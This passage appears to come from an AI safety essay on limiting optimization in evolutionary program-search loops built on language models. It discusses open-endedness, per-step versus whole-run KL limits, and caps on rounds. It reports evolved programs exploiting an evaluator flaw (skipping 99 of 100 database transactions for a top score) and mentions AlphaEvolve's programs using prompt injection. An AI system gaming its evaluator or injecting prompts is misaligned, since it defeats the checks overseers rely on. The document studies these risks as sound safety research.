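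Improbability matters more for mild optimization, and the evidence on it differs between cases. Five FunSearch runs that used only the starting prompt produced about 12.5 million programs in all, and none found the admissible set of 3,003 lists. If the programs were independent, each one's chance of success was very probably below 1 in 4 million. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, by contrast, one of 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's result.

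A language model normally gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write any program that fits within its length limit. If sampling is restricted to the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability, the model can't write some programs from a given prompt because they need an excluded token. A loop can still reach such a program if a later prompt makes that token likely enough to be included.

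For the argument to hold, the result only has to be improbable given the starting prompt, not new to the world. Safety doesn't depend on novelty either, because a harmful plan can be well known, as prompt injection was before AlphaEvolve's programs used it.

### Open-ended search within fixed limits

Some researchers want AI systems that keep making discoveries indefinitely. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this property, called *open-endedness*, through an observer who watches a system produce a series of objects and learns to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting object T after seeing the first t objects. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both

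- novel, meaning that for every t and every later object T there is a still later object T′ that is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]
- learnable, meaning that seeing more objects makes any later one easier to predict: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T

Here E stands for the average over the system's randomness. A television that shows random noise fails the test because the observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. If the television keeps switching to unrelated channels, it always shows something new, but earlier channels don't help predict later ones.

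By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed set of data is not open-ended for an observer who can learn the same data. Hughes and colleagues add that its prompt could change this, because a model could in principle keep combining ideas in new ways if an outside check of validity guided what went into the prompt. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have this structure, although Hughes and colleagues consider FunSearch too specialized to count as a general solution.

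The main objection to calling these searches open-ended is that people fix the search space. Gideoni and colleagues call this a confined form of open-endedness, because the systems don't change the parts of the problem that matter most. For example, when the researchers limited the functions in the minimum overlap problem to 10 steps, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3824, worse than the best known value of 0.3809. With the same limit on the second autocorrelation problem, ShinkaEvolve reached only 0.868 and the baselines 0.867, while AlphaEvolve had reached 0.8962 without it.

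Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time. One of their examples is AdA, an agent trained on a huge collection of simulated tasks. It stops producing much that is new after about a month of training. A search for cap sets has an even clearer limit, because no set in eight dimensions can have more than 6,561 points.

The fixed search space also matters for safety. However strong a search for cap sets becomes, the evaluator accepts only cap sets. This restriction probably did more than the mildness of the proposals to keep the mathematical searches harmless, though none of the experiments tested this by removing the restriction. The restriction also makes the cases poor evidence about systems that can act freely in the world, where no one can list the possible results in advance.

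### What small steps are good for

Small steps can make a search easier to follow. Hughes and colleagues give the example of POET, which evolves simulated terrains together with agents that learn to cross them. Each change is small, so a terrain's earlier versions are a good guide to what it looks like now. A person can read AlphaEvolve's 15 changes to its matrix program much more easily than the 2,304 coefficients the program found. FunSearch's researchers discovered a useful symmetry by reading an evolved function.

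One can therefore see these searches as encouraging, because ordinary steps produced valuable results and people can still study the programs and their ancestors. Zhang and colleagues also found that the best models in their tests mostly refined what they already had, so small steps need not be a handicap.

Reading each step has limits, though, because programs from search mode are hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues warn that people may become unable to oversee a system as its products grow more complex.

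A reviewer also can't easily tell where a step will lead. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, each round selected three parents. The highest-scoring parent had the strongest descendant in 10 of the 21 rounds that could be compared, only slightly more than the 7 expected from picking a parent at random.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that a system in which people and AI build on each other's knowledge may cause problems that nobody foresaw, even if every part of it is safe. They are writing about the parts of a system, so applying their point to mild proposals in a search is an inference. The quantilizer makes the point about mild proposals precise, since its guarantee weakens with every dependent step.

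The loop that Zhang and colleagues used shows how fast this can happen. It drew parents from the top fifth of the current pool, which makes each program in that fifth roughly five times as likely to be chosen as under a random draw. Multiplied over 30 rounds, the factor can reach 5³⁰, or about 10²¹. This calculation is only illustrative, because a pool of evolved programs is not a trusted distribution and the loop also selected which programs stayed in the pool.

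### A limit on the whole run

The alternative is to limit how far the entire search may move from where it started, by comparing the final program with what the proposer would write for the starting prompt. Such a limit does restrict the search as a whole, but it can greatly reduce its capability.

The example with 100 coins makes the cost exact. Among all the ways to shift the distribution by a given number of nats, the one that gives the most heads on average is to bias every coin equally. If each coin then shows heads with probability p, the divergence from fair coins is

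KL = 100 · [ln 2 + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)]

Setting this equal to the limit and solving for p gives the best possible average.

| Limit on the whole search | Highest possible average number of heads |
|---|---|
| 1.4 nats (as in best-of-10) | 58 |
| 5 nats | 66 |
| 12.8 nats (as in best-of-1,000,000) | 75 |
| 69.3 nats | 100 |

A rule that lets each proposal turn over only one random coin doesn't restrict the final result, since the search still reaches 100 heads after about 450 proposals. But a limit of 5 nats on the whole search stops it at about 66 heads, however long it runs.

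This trade-off fits the prediction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a uniform limit on optimization would hurt performance too much. But how much performance is lost depends on the problem. If a third of a model's answers are already excellent, the system needs only ln 3, or about 1.1, nats of optimization to return an excellent answer every time. A strict limit therefore hurts performance less when the proposer is better, although people then have to trust the proposer more.

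In real systems, one can rarely calculate the divergence of a whole run, so a practical limit would probably cap the number of rounds or samples instead. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Evolution or Illusion?* on how much this would worsen results. They ran three evolutionary loops on five tasks, with 40 separate runs of 200 iterations for each combination. They then used the records to work out how best to divide a budget between more runs and longer ones.

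The best way to divide a fixed number of programs between separate runs and iterations within each run varied greatly. In a comparison with about 800 programs per loop on one task, scheduling requests to language models, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations, while EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196. At that budget, a cap of 50 iterations per run would have allowed OpenEvolve's best division but ruled out EvoX's. With all 8,000 programs, EvoX gained nothing from going beyond 60 iterations per run.

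More separate runs can partly make up for a cap on rounds, and they add little selection, at most 2.7 nats for choosing the best of 40. But they also give the search more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator. On a task that involved ordering 100 database transactions, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The evaluator gave this more than four times the score of any earlier result. AdaEvolve's results on this task stopped improving after 40 iterations, so the exploit had probably appeared by then and a cap at that point would not have prevented it.

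A cap on rounds also doesn't limit any optimization that the evolved programs do themselves. In search mode, designers would have to limit the programs' computing time too. They could cut the limit from 100 seconds to one, for example, but a clever routine can achieve more in one second than a crude one can in 100.

Designers must also decide what counts as a step, such as a single token or a whole program. Sampling only from the likeliest 95 percent of tokens makes each allowed token at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as before. These increases multiply, so a program of 200 tokens can become about 28,500 times as likely. A limit on each token can therefore still allow a large change in a program's probability, and a limit on each program can allow a large total change over a run.

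A limit on each run also fails to restrict the final result if later runs build on earlier ones, as ThetaEvolve did when it started from AlphaEvolve's solution. If each run may move 5 nats from its own starting program, ten runs in a row can move up to 50 nats from the original one. To restrict the final result, the limit has to apply to the total distance from the first run's starting program, even if other people did the earlier runs.
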